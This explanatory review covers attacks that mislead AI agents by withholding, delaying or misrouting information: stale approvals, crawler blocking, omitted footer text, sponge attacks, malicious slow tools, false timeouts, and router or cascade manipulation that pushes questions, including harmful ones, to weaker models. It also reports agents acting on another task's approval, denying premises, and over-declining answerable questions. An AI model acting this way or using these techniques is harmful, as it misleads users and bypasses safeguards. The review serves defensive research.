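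*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that pass genuine tool results to the wrong task, includes a small test of that situation. An agent using GPT-5.5 had to confirm that it had approval to share a file and then share it, but it received an approval from another task instead. The researchers varied the age of this approval and either showed or hid labels giving its age and version.

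When the results were very old, the agent shared the wrong file in all ten trials without labels and in six of ten with them. When the results were fresh or of intermediate age, it shared the wrong file in every trial, whether or not it could see the labels.

Ten trials are weak evidence, because with six errors in ten, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If the labels had no effect and four of the 20 trials succeeded, all four would fall into the same group of ten by chance about 9% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, ten trials with the same model and task, a fresh result and no labels gave an error rate of 0.70, while the matching condition in the label test gave 1.00. The test also covered only one model and one task. It does not isolate the effect of age, because the approval belonged to another task and using it would have been wrong even if it had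 been new.

Labels also depend on correct dates. When Murshed shuffled the timestamps, sorting by date put the current fact first in only 48.4% of cases, down from 92.5%. A memory that keeps whichever version arrives last is unaffected by wrong dates, but it fails when information arrives out of order. When the older version arrived last for half of the facts, the accuracy of one such memory fell from 97.2% to 48.6%. It then held only an outdated note for each of those facts, with no conflicting note that could have revealed the error. Replacing a note only when the new one had a later date fixed this, but not when the dates were wrong.

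A label could give the time of a fetch, the page's publication date or the date when a fact became true, and these can all differ. If OpenAI's service works as Chen and colleagues suspect, a label with the time of the latest fetch would make an old copy look current.

Even a correct label on a copy cannot show what has changed since the copy was made. If the pharmacist's agent has only the 1 June copy of the recall database, it can learn of a later recall only by reaching the database again or finding the notice somewhere else.

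## What fills the gap when a good source is missing?

When a good source is missing, an AI system can use other sources, answer from what it learned in training, or decline to answer, and each choice carries a different risk for the user. Most of the evidence here comes from cases without an attacker, in which website owners block AI companies for their own reasons or researchers test models on facts too recent for them to know. Only the study of Office files tested a deliberate attack.

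### Which websites keep AI crawlers out

A website's owner can use a robots.txt file to list which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may read the site, but a crawler can ignore it. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers in these files. They started with 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news outlets, and compared the two groups.

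Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that 23% of the reputable sites did so in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, which collects training data. The share reached 50% by January 2024.

In May 2025, about 50% of reputable sites and 5% of misinformation sites barred GPTBot. Suppose a crawler could otherwise read 100 sites of each kind. If it obeys the files, it can read 50 reputable sites and 95 misinformation sites, so the misinformation share rises from 50% to about 66% without anyone adding a false page. Whatever the starting mix, the ratio of misinformation sites to reputable ones is multiplied by the same factor:

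(1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.50) = 1.9

In a set of 90 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, the misinformation share would rise from 10% to about 17%. This calculation is based on sites rather than pages and leaves out any filtering developers do afterwards.

GPTBot affects what future models learn, but not what a system reads while answering a question. OpenAI fetches pages for individual users with a different program, ChatGPT-User, which about 45% of reputable sites barred, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. However, some live fetchers ignore robots.txt. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring it, 26 reputable sites that had allowed the crawler partial access barred it completely.

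Some websites also refuse to send pages to programs that identify themselves as AI crawlers. On this measure, the gap almost disappeared for ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, which 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked. Robots.txt therefore makes misinformation sites look more open than they are. When the two measures are combined, a smaller gap remains, with at least 40% of reputable sites closed to ClaudeBot compared with at most 29% of misinformation sites.

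Popularity may explain part of the difference, because popular sites restrict crawlers more often and reputable sites tend to be more popular. Of the 14 misinformation sites the researchers could check among the 10,000 most popular websites, four (29%) barred at least one AI crawler. That is well above the 9.1% for misinformation sites in general but still well below the figure for reputable sites.

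### Political balance and training data

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found both a similar divide and a political one among 3,668 news outlets.

| Type of outlet | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
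| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

These ratings also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the study does not independently confirm the divide between reliable and unreliable sites. But the researchers did check the political pattern against records of which websites registered US Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. Among sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. In September 2022, before many sites began barring AI crawlers, balanced and partisan sites were about equally likely to bar the crawler of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training.

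It is less clear how much this has changed the training data. In FineWeb, a large training dataset made from Common Crawl, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that crawler restrictions caused the rise, and the comparison begins three years before GPTBot existed. They also report much larger increases for other periods, so the size of the change is uncertain. One measure of quality improved, with the share of FineWeb text that a model rated as highly educational growing from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

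A source can also be missing for one AI company but not another. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but bar those of other AI companies, a difference Bouchaud and Ramaciotti link to licensing agreements.

### What answers cite instead

Access to a website does not determine how much it influences an answer. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, put 100 news questions to four AI tools and examined more than 2,500 links in their answers. The BBC, which had tried to block AI companies, never appeared as a source in ChatGPT or Gemini. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, used the BBC in 52.5% of answers, and Perplexity used it in 36%. Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity did so even though the BBC blocks its crawlers.

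ChatGPT cited the Guardian most often, in 58% of answers, followed by Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. In this test, other established outlets filled the gap rather than misinformation sites. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which may help explain its prominence. IPPR's published results cover only which outlets the tools cited, not whether the answers were accurate or slanted. The test also had no comparison in which ChatGPT could read the BBC.

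An AI system may also reconstruct an article it has not read. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes a test of Atlas, an OpenAI web browser with a built-in agent, which seemed to avoid publications that were suing OpenAI. When the testers asked it to summarise an article from one of them, PCMag, it used tweets about the article, syndicated copies, mentions in other outlets and related coverage. For New York Times stories, according to The Decoder, it used reports from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. Such a summary may be accurate, but it can miss whatever only the original reported. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity failed more visibly when Columbia Journalism Review asked for an MIT Technology Review article, as both replied that they could not read it because the publication had blocked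 their crawlers.

Unreliable sources are more likely to fill the gap when reliable outlets have written little about a subject. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) examined why chatbots sometimes cite disinformation websites linked to the Kremlin. Some earlier studies had blamed a deliberate Russian effort to flood the web with material for AI systems. This small study found little evidence of that and pointed instead to "data voids", or gaps in credible information. The researchers, quoted by Pulse-Z, report that 8% of answers referred to these websites, mostly to debunk them. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

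### When no source contains the fact

If no available source contains the fact, the model has to recognise that it does not know. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with Minecraft, a video game whose makers keep adding new items. Models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had answers in that version. The other 300 concerned details that appeared only on pages created later, so the correct response was to say the information was missing.

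The researchers tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration answered the questions from memory, then with five passages from a single search, and then with the option of up to two more rounds of searching. The first three rows of the table cover the 300 unanswerable questions.

| Response | Memory only | One search | Option of more searches |
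|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the item or feature existed | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gave an answer (approximate remainder) | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One question was how many points of protection copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is four, but the item was not yet in the wiki. After one search, Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Llama 3.3 70B answered eight from memory. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so provided no protection.

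Thakur and colleagues call the last kind of reply a premise denial. The model assumes that a premise it cannot verify is false, which is the same mistake an agent makes when it finds no recall notice and tells the pharmacist there is no recall. Counting these replies as abstentions would hide that mistake.

A single search significantly increased correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations, even though it could never find the answer. This is possibly because related passages make a gap easier to notice, as when a list of horse armor includes four materials but not copper. If so, losing one document could be less dangerous than losing the whole search function, although this experiment did not compare the two.

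When models could search again, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. The experiment did not separate the effects of repeated searching from those of having more text in the context, so it is unclear which caused the decline. In a separate test, retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention.

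Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining. Without search, extended reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of the 13 models where it could be turned on or off, and increased it in none. When models stopped abstaining, they most often denied the question's premise instead.

Training a model to abstain more often can also make it decline questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, which was trained this way, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the wiki could answer. A strict instruction to use only the supplied passages, the kind that produced abstention in all 147 runs in *In RAG We Trust?*, also made models decline many answerable questions.

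The benchmark covers one game, and the instructions included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' information. A simple warning might reduce premise denials, but the researchers did not test one. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

Users may find it hard to tell when a model has answered from memory. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four AI models on 2,267 Canadian news stories without web search. Of the responses that showed knowledge of the news, 92% named no source, according to the full report from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

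### Choosing not to look

A system can also create its own gap by failing to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about general knowledge, and half came from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training data ended, as far as the researchers knew. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer". The researchers ran each product with and without its own search tool. When the tool was available, the model decided whether to use it.

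All five products answered at least 98.5% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without searching. The table shows the results for the news questions.

| Product | Searched when it could | Correct, search available | Declined, search available | Correct, no search | Declined, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% | 14% | 37% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 83% | 16% | 24% | 70% |
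| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Unknown | 59% | 33% | 32% | 59% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 42% | 47% | 39% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% (unverified) | 26% | 70% | 19% | 77% |

Mistral Small was correct in 38 of the 39 cases in which it searched. But in almost half of all cases, it chose "Not enough information to answer" without searching. The results for Gemini and Claude are little evidence of how those models behave, because the test software recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not one had taken place, and may have failed to pass Claude's search results on to the final answer.

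The wording of a question affected whether a product searched. GPT-5 mini and Grok ran a search on 98% to 99% of news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of those without one. A pharmacist who asks whether the manufacturer has recalled a batch gives no such cue, although the answer may have changed that morning.

Without search, these products declined 43% to 77% of the news questions, compared with an average of 17.1% for models answering from memory in DeclineCraft. The format probably explains part of the difference. Pathirage and Srijomkwan offered abstention as one of five printed options, whereas DeclineCraft's Minecraft questions required a written reply. The automated fact-checkers that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked also had a label for insufficient evidence, and often used it when evidence disappeared. But the studies also used different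 models and subjects, so the effect of the format is uncertain.

The multiple-choice format also made guessing easier. When the products answered news questions without search, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, often because the question or the options contained clues, so only about 5% to 18% of all the news questions received a wrong answer. A pharmacist's question about a particular batch contains no such clues.

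### Text missing from inside a document

A system can find the right document and still miss the relevant part. AI products usually read an Office file through an extractor, a program that converts it to plain text. Li tested ten widely used extractors and found 12 kinds of visible content that at least one of them leaves out. Eight of these were in Word files, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In a sample of 1,000 real Word files, 56% had text in a footer and 13% had footnotes. Content can therefore be lost without an attacker, although many footers contain nothing that would change an answer.

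To test a deliberate omission, Li created an equipment manual that stated the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, only in the footer. Li gave the file to eight AI products, ten times each, and counted an attack as successful if the response left out the limit without mentioning a discrepancy. This happened in 46 of the 80 trials, or 58%. Gemini and three coding agents (Copilot CLI, Codex and Antigravity) missed the limit every time, and Claude's chat assistant missed it six times. ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code never missed it.

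The result depended mainly on how each product read the file, not on how capable its model was. In a separate test, Li gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 and asked for the maximum pressure. All three replied that it was not stated, but answered 80 psi when the text included the footer's information.

The answer "Not stated" is wrong about the manual, although it is true of the text the model received. It at least gives the user a reason to check the file. The chat assistants had been asked only to summarise the file, and a summary gives no such warning. It can leave out the safety limit even when every sentence in it is correct.

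Li also built Prism, an extractor that follows the Office format's rules about what appears on the page, and it restored the footer. Li used only a few files for each attack, so the 58% describes how these products handled one kind of omission in October 2026, not a general failure rate.

### Fewer sources or only one side

A gap skews an answer when the missing material supports a different conclusion from what remains. If reputable and misinformation sites were equally likely to bar crawlers, 100 of each might shrink to 50 of each. Answers would draw on fewer sources and might lack detail, but the balance would stay the same. When mostly reputable sites bar crawlers, misinformation sites make up a larger share of the sources that remain.

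How much a missing source affects an answer depends on whether another source can supply the same fact. Reuters and the Guardian will usually report the main facts of a major news story, so losing access to the BBC may narrow an AI system's range of perspectives without making its answer wrong. In the pharmacist's case, the recall notice may be the only document that says the tablets are unsafe. Product labels and pharmacy websites will all describe a normal medicine, so adding more of them will only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

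Questions about whether something exists are especially vulnerable, because a missing document looks the same as a negative answer. If the pharmacist asks whether there is a recall and the notice is missing, the search results seem to support "no". By contrast, if the label is missing when the pharmacist asks for the correct dose, the agent has no number to report unless it finds or invents one.

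Researchers have rarely compared losing decisive evidence with losing the same amount of ordinary evidence. *APTInvestBench* did, but it did not test what a system concludes about the one event whose evidence is missing.

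## Can slowing a system or forcing a weaker model change its answers?

Slowing an AI system usually makes it more expensive to run without changing its answers much. Forcing it to use a weaker model can change them a great deal if that model is clearly worse at the task. An attacker might overload a system to make it time out and switch to a weaker model, but each available experiment covers only part of that sequence.

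Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratory tests of deliberate attacks. The exceptions are an accidental fault at the launch of GPT-5 and a fallback that Anthropic announced.

### Attacks on cost and time

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues applied the idea to models that reason at length before they answer. Their attack, OverThink, placed distracting problems in content that a model would read while answering a question. The model then used many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. The attack was harder to notice because the model still answered the user's question.

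Agents give an attacker more opportunities because every tool call takes time and every result lengthens the context, which makes later calls to the model more expensive. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658.

The increase can also be small enough to go unnoticed. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) studied an attacker who can only send questions to an agent. The attacker rewords a question so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent to make more tool calls than it needs. Across six models, the average increase ranged from 0.9 to 3.6 calls per question. With a limit of 15 calls, the share of questions on which an agent reached the limit rose by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

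Accuracy changed little, by between +0.9 and −2.6 points across eight combinations of model and agent software. This is surprising, because the attack also changed where one agent got its information. After the rewording, that agent replaced some tools with similar ones, for example using a general web search instead of a search of scientific papers. The substitutes were apparently good enough for most of the questions. A pharmacist's agent might give worse answers if it replaced the recall database with a general web search.

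Li and Wang call for agent software that takes cost into account. Their main experiments relied on a limit on tool calls, which caps the expense but doesn't stop an agent from wasting the calls it has.

An attacker can also supply the slow tool. In *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a tool in a public directory, a user installs it and an agent calls it. The tool then runs with the agent's access to files on the user's computer. Hu and colleagues sort the possible harm into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The availability category includes tools that respond very slowly, monopolise the computer's processors, or encrypt the files holding an agent's memory or documents.

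To study detection, the researchers had AI coding models write 100 harmful tools of each kind and confirmed their effects in a controlled environment. A tool counted as slow if it took more than 60 seconds to respond. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, missed all 100 slow tools. Six scanners together missed only 16, but one general-purpose code checker caught just as many alone, and it also flagged 51% to 82% of harmless software projects, depending on the category. Waiting and retrying are normal in software, so a scanner that reads the code will struggle to tell a harmful delay from an ordinary one.

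Hu and colleagues measured whether the tools were slow, but not what agents told their users as a result. A slow tool that eventually returns the right data gives the agent the same information as a fast one, so the delay can change the answer only if the agent, its software or the user stops waiting. Encrypting the agent's documents affects answers more directly, because it removes information the agent may need. The six scanners together missed 76 of the 100 tools that encrypted documents.

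### False timeouts and unfinished tasks

Chen, Lyu and colleagues come closer to linking a slowdown with a worse result. Their agents carried out 127 simulated customer-service tasks in areas such as air travel, retail and banking. The attacker could change what the tools returned, but not the model or the software that managed the agent.

The researchers tested three attacks at several strengths. One added text that stayed in the context and made each later step require more computation. Another made a single tool result extremely long. The third gave the agent a false timeout error without running the tool. The table shows results for the strongest version of each attack on an agent using Qwen3.8-Flash.

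| Attack | Tokens per task, no defence | Tokens per task, with defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One very long tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not stated | 3 points lower than without |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

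Token use was a poor guide to harm. Four false timeouts increased the undefended agent's token use by only 22% but cut its task completion rate from 76% to 43%. An operator who monitored only token use would notice the very long tool result, which increased usage fivefold, but might overlook the timeouts.

The experiment tests how an agent reacts when it is told that a tool timed out. It does not measure the effect of delay itself, because the error messages arrived immediately. The score also does not distinguish an agent that admits it could not finish from one that tells the customer something false. Fault tests have examined that difference, with mixed results for timeouts.

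The message was also false, since no tool had timed out. If an attacker actually slowed the tool, the agent would get a similar message that was true, and it couldn't tell the two situations apart.

### A budget that retries cannot renew

In the *Bounded Autonomy* defence, trusted software called the host controls how many tokens the agent can use. The host divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single token limit, based on how many tokens similar tasks used in normal runs. This limit covers all retries, restarts and changes of plan. The host also checks whether a subtask is complete, for example by looking at the booking record, instead of relying on a tool's report of success.

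Before each call to the model, the host reserves the most that the call could cost:

q = input tokens + maximum output tokens

The actual cost, c, can never exceed q. If too little of the budget remains to cover q, the call does not go ahead. The total for the whole task therefore stays within a fixed cap, H:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ H

The host reserves 10% of H for recovery. When an attack or fault interrupts a subtask, the agent can use this reserve to retry it, up to three times per task.

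The reserve was essential. Averaged over all strengths of the false-timeout attack, the defended agent completed 55% of its tasks with the reserve and 31% without it. The undefended agent also averaged about 55%. A strict budget with no reserve for recovery would therefore have harmed the agent's work more than the attack did, because it stopped tasks that the agent could still have finished.

Even with the reserve, the defence mainly limits token use. It cut this by 77% against the longest tool results but by only 5% against the strongest false-timeout attack. Against that timeout attack, it raised task completion by five points, or about six tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one under the strongest timeout attack.

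The design also suits tasks that change a record better than tasks that only look something up. A host can check whether an airline booking has changed, but the pharmacist's question about a recall changes no record. The host could check that answer only by consulting the recall database, which may be the source that has stopped responding.

### How systems choose between models

Many services save money by using a cheap model for easy questions and an expensive one for hard questions. A router makes this choice before either model answers. It estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer to question q and compares this with a threshold, α:

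use the strong model if P(strong is better | q) ≥ α; otherwise use the weak one

Raising α saves money by sending more questions to the weak model. A router usually judges a question by its wording, which may not reveal what is at stake. The question "Has the manufacturer recalled this batch?" is short and looks easy, so a router might send it to the weak model even if no attacker interferes.

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first. A separate component scores the answer, and the system either returns it or passes the question to the next, stronger model. FrugalGPT, an early cascade, reportedly cut costs by up to 98% compared with always using a strong model, with only a small loss of quality. But if the scoring component accepts a poor answer, the question never reaches the stronger model.

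In both designs, using a weaker model differs from removing a source, because the weaker model can have the same recall notice in its context as the stronger one and still make worse use of it. Most models can easily find a batch number in one short notice, but they are more likely to make mistakes when comparing 63 notices with overlapping batch ranges.

### Pushing questions to the stronger model

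The best-known attack on routers improves the answers. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) added short strings of text to questions so that routers would classify them as difficult and send them to the strong model. An attacker might do this to run up a company's costs or to get expensive answers for less.

The researchers first attacked four openly available routers whose inner workings they knew. The same string worked on many questions, and the attack sent 88–100% of all questions to the strong model. Average scores on school mathematics problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Scores changed much less on a general-knowledge test where the two models were about equally good.

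The strings also affected some commercial routers, although the researchers did not know how these worked. At Unify, they raised the cost of a set of 72 questions by about 70%. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o and made the set more than eight times as expensive, while the rest had no such effect. NotDiamond was less affected, and 15% to 21% of the questions meant for its weak model moved to the strong one. The tests were done around November 2024, and the companies may have changed their routers since.

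A perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered questions for one router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When the researchers made the added text look more natural, the filter caught none. They also considered having another model reword each question, but that could cost as much as the router saves. A cheaper option is to watch for users whose questions go to the strong model unusually often, although an attacker could spread the questions over many accounts.

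A defence of this kind can itself lower the quality of an answer. Shafran and colleagues mention the option of sending every suspicious question to the weak model. An honest user who triggered a false alarm would then get a worse answer without knowing why.

### Pushing questions to the weaker model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers in both directions. To lower the quality of someone else's answers, its attacker has to intercept the user's question and add text before it reaches the router. This requires a high level of access, enough to rewrite the question itself.

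The strong model was GPT-4o, which solved 58% of a sample of school mathematics problems in this test. The weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, which solved 14%. Normally, half of the questions went to each. The table shows what happened when the attacker could see the router's scores. The last column is a simple calculation of the score to expect if the added text changed only the choice of model:

expected score = w × 14 + (1 − w) × 58

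Here w is the share of questions that went to the weak model.

| Router's method | Normal score | Sent to the weak model under attack | Score under attack | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 38.0 | 97.4% | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 34.0 | 86.9% | 18.1 | 19.8 |
| Similarity to earlier questions | 38.0 | 85.4% | 21.5 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 33.0 | 50.9% | 33.8 | 35.6 |

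The measured and expected scores are close, so the change of model explains nearly all of the drop. The added text apparently did little to confuse the models themselves. This is unusually clear evidence that an attacker can make a system's answers worse by changing which model it uses, without adding false facts about the subject.

The damage depends on the gap between the two models. On a general-knowledge test in the same study, GPT-4o scored 73 and Mixtral 60. If questions were split evenly between them, the average score would be about 66.5, so sending every question to Mixtral would lower it by only 6.5 points. Many services now pair models that are both far stronger than these two, and on easy questions the gap may be close to zero.

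Pushing questions to the weak model was also harder than pushing them to the strong one. In most cases the attack moved fewer than 60% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the strong model. With the router based on a fine-tuned language model, the added text sometimes sent more questions to the strong model instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that odd text makes a question look more complex, which would make a router more likely to choose the strong model.

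A weaker model can also have weaker safeguards. With the matrix-factorisation router, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73% under attack.

The researchers' defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small detector that checks each question before it reaches the router. It compares the new question with four normal ones, decides whether each pair belongs to the same category, and takes a majority vote. It detected nearly all the altered questions in the main tests, wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal ones on average, and took nine milliseconds per question. When the researchers used full knowledge of how a router worked to adapt an attack to the detector, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded.

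Those success rates are for questions pushed to the stronger model, and the researchers trained the detector mainly with that attack in mind. The detector also blocks the questions it flags, so if someone tampered with the pharmacist's question on the way, the pharmacist would get no answer instead of a possibly worse one, which is at least easier to notice.

### Attacking both parts of a cascade

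A cascade gives an attacker two targets, the cheap model and the component that judges its answers. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) added text to questions to influence both. The text can make the cheap model give a wrong answer and the judging component accept it. It can also make the judging component keep rejecting good answers, so the system calls more expensive models unnecessarily.

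The researchers tested 33 cascades on nine datasets. They considered attackers who knew how the cascade worked and attackers who could see only its answers, response times or costs. Attacks with a single aim reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, increased token costs by up to 148.9% or increased running time by up to 108.9%. No single attack produced all three of these maximum effects.

Attacks that combined both aims made systems slower or more expensive and also less accurate. This result connects cost with answer quality more directly than most other studies do, but it does not show that the delay caused the errors, because the added text produced each effect separately. Some of the wrong answers also came from text designed to mislead the cheap, weaker model, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the switch to that model and the misleading text. Running the cheap model alone on the original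 questions would help to separate these two effects.

Sun and colleagues argue that this weakness is built into the usual cascade design, because every later step depends on an early decision. They call for defences that protect the models and the judging component together.

### A broken router and an announced fallback

Routing can fail without an attacker, as it did when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 used a router to choose between a faster model and one that reasons for longer. The day after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the router had been down for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He also said the company would make it clearer which model was answering.

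Altman gave no figures, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. But the fault shows that when part of a system becomes unavailable, users can get worse answers. ChatGPT still replied, and users could not tell from an individual reply that the router had failed. Someone could also influence the same router on purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a report that adding a short phrase to a harmful request sent it to a faster and less secure model.

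Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, also used a weaker model for some requests, but by design. The company announced that its safeguards would redirect these requests, so users and developers could allow for this when they tested the system or received a disappointing answer. In the GPT-5 case, they learned of the problem only afterwards.

Even when a provider announces that it sometimes falls back to a weaker model, users may not be told when this happens in a particular conversation. The pharmacist could not tell from a general policy which model answered the question about the tablets. A label on the reply would identify the model, but it would not show whether the stronger model would have answered differently.

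### From overload to a changed answer

An attacker can change an answer by overloading a system only if the overload causes a delay that exceeds a time limit, the system then switches to a fallback, and the fallback gives a different answer. The table shows how much of this sequence researchers have tested.

| Step | Evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| An attack causes extra work or delay | Measured in agents, tools and cascades | How much delay a large commercial service would suffer |
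| The delay causes a timeout | Not measured; Li and Wang recorded agents reaching a limit on tool calls instead | Whether the delays in these studies would exceed real time limits |
| The timeout leads to a worse result | Measured by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, with false timeout messages | Whether the result is a false answer or an honest failure |
| The timeout makes the system use a weaker model | Not measured | How often services do this, and whether they tell the user |
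| The weaker model gives a worse answer | Measured by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who changed the question to influence the router | Whether the same drop would follow an overload |

The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps:

P(changed answer) = P(timeout) × P(fallback, given a timeout) × P(different answer, given the fallback)

The published results cannot supply these numbers, because they come from different systems and attacks. If the three steps were independent and each had a probability of one half, the whole sequence would succeed one time in eight. But the steps could be closely linked. A service under heavy load might time out and switch models for the same reason, which would make the whole sequence much more likely than if the steps were independent.

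The effect also depends on whether the system falls back to a weaker model or loses a source. If an overloaded service switches the pharmacist to a weaker model that can still read the recall notice, the answer may well be right, but even the best model has to work without the notice if the recall database times out. In Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues, larger models were not significantly better at recognising this kind of gap, so a stronger model is a poor substitute for a source that has stopped responding.

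## How plausible are these attacks against agents in use today?

An attacker could plausibly mislead an agent by withholding information, but no confirmed case is known outside research. Researchers have tested most parts of such an attack separately, usually in laboratories and often using faults rather than a deliberate attack. Li's test of text missing from Office files comes closest to a complete demonstration on commercial products.

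### What each kind of attacker can reach

What an attacker can do depends on their position. The table lists five positions that published studies assume or imitate.

| Position | Access needed | Effect shown | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of documents | Permission to add or edit a page or file that the system reads | Refusals (Shafran and colleagues) or vague answers (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues) to chosen questions; a missing safety limit (Li) | Laboratory retrieval systems; Li used live products |
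| Owner of a source | Control of the website or database | Answers from old copies, and errors that outlast a repair (Chen, Canini and colleagues; no attack) | Live services reading the researchers' own websites |
| Provider of a tool | A user who installs or connects the tool | Task completion down from 76% to 43% after false timeouts (Chen, Lyu and colleagues) | Laboratory |
| Party on the network | The ability to block, delay or change traffic | Shutdowns of a simulated chemical plant (Krotofil and colleagues); worse answers after a switch to a weaker model (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | Simulation and laboratory |
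| Ordinary user | The ability to send questions | Unnecessary tool calls (Li and Wang); questions moved to a more expensive model (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues) | Laboratory agents; laboratory and live routers |

Among the tests on live services, only Li's produced misleading answers by deliberately omitting information. Chen, Canini and colleagues measured ordinary behaviour, and the live routers moved questions to a better model.

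Ordinary users are in the weakest position to carry out these attacks. They mostly affect the answers to their own questions, and could harm other people's answers only by overloading a shared service. No study has tested that whole sequence, from the overload to the harmed answers.

The owner of a source has far more control but less need to be subtle, since an owner who wants AI systems to repeat a false claim can publish it. Withholding information would suit an owner who wants a true fact to go unnoticed without publishing a lie. Owners already withhold pages from AI systems on a large scale, as the crawler rules on news sites show, but they do so openly and for reasons such as licensing.

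The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a test of an AI agent against a network attacker who blocks authentic data. The studies of industrial control and software updates examined such attackers. The table's only network attack on a language-model system changes the user's question, not the sources.

### Why the risk deserves attention

Agents rely on many services that their developers do not control. The reference design in *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes one or more models, which may run remotely, along with outside tools, storage for long-term memory and databases for retrieval. If an answer requires ten such services, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all ten work together 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0%, of the time. Roughly one question in a hundred would then meet a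 fault with no attacker involved, which would make a deliberate fault harder to distinguish from an ordinary one.

Fewer people may also be checking the results. OWASP cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that a third of business software will use agents by 2028, and that these agents will make 15% of everyday work decisions on their own. If an answer doesn't mention the recall database, a pharmacist might wonder why, but a program that receives only "no recall found" will release the tablets for sale.

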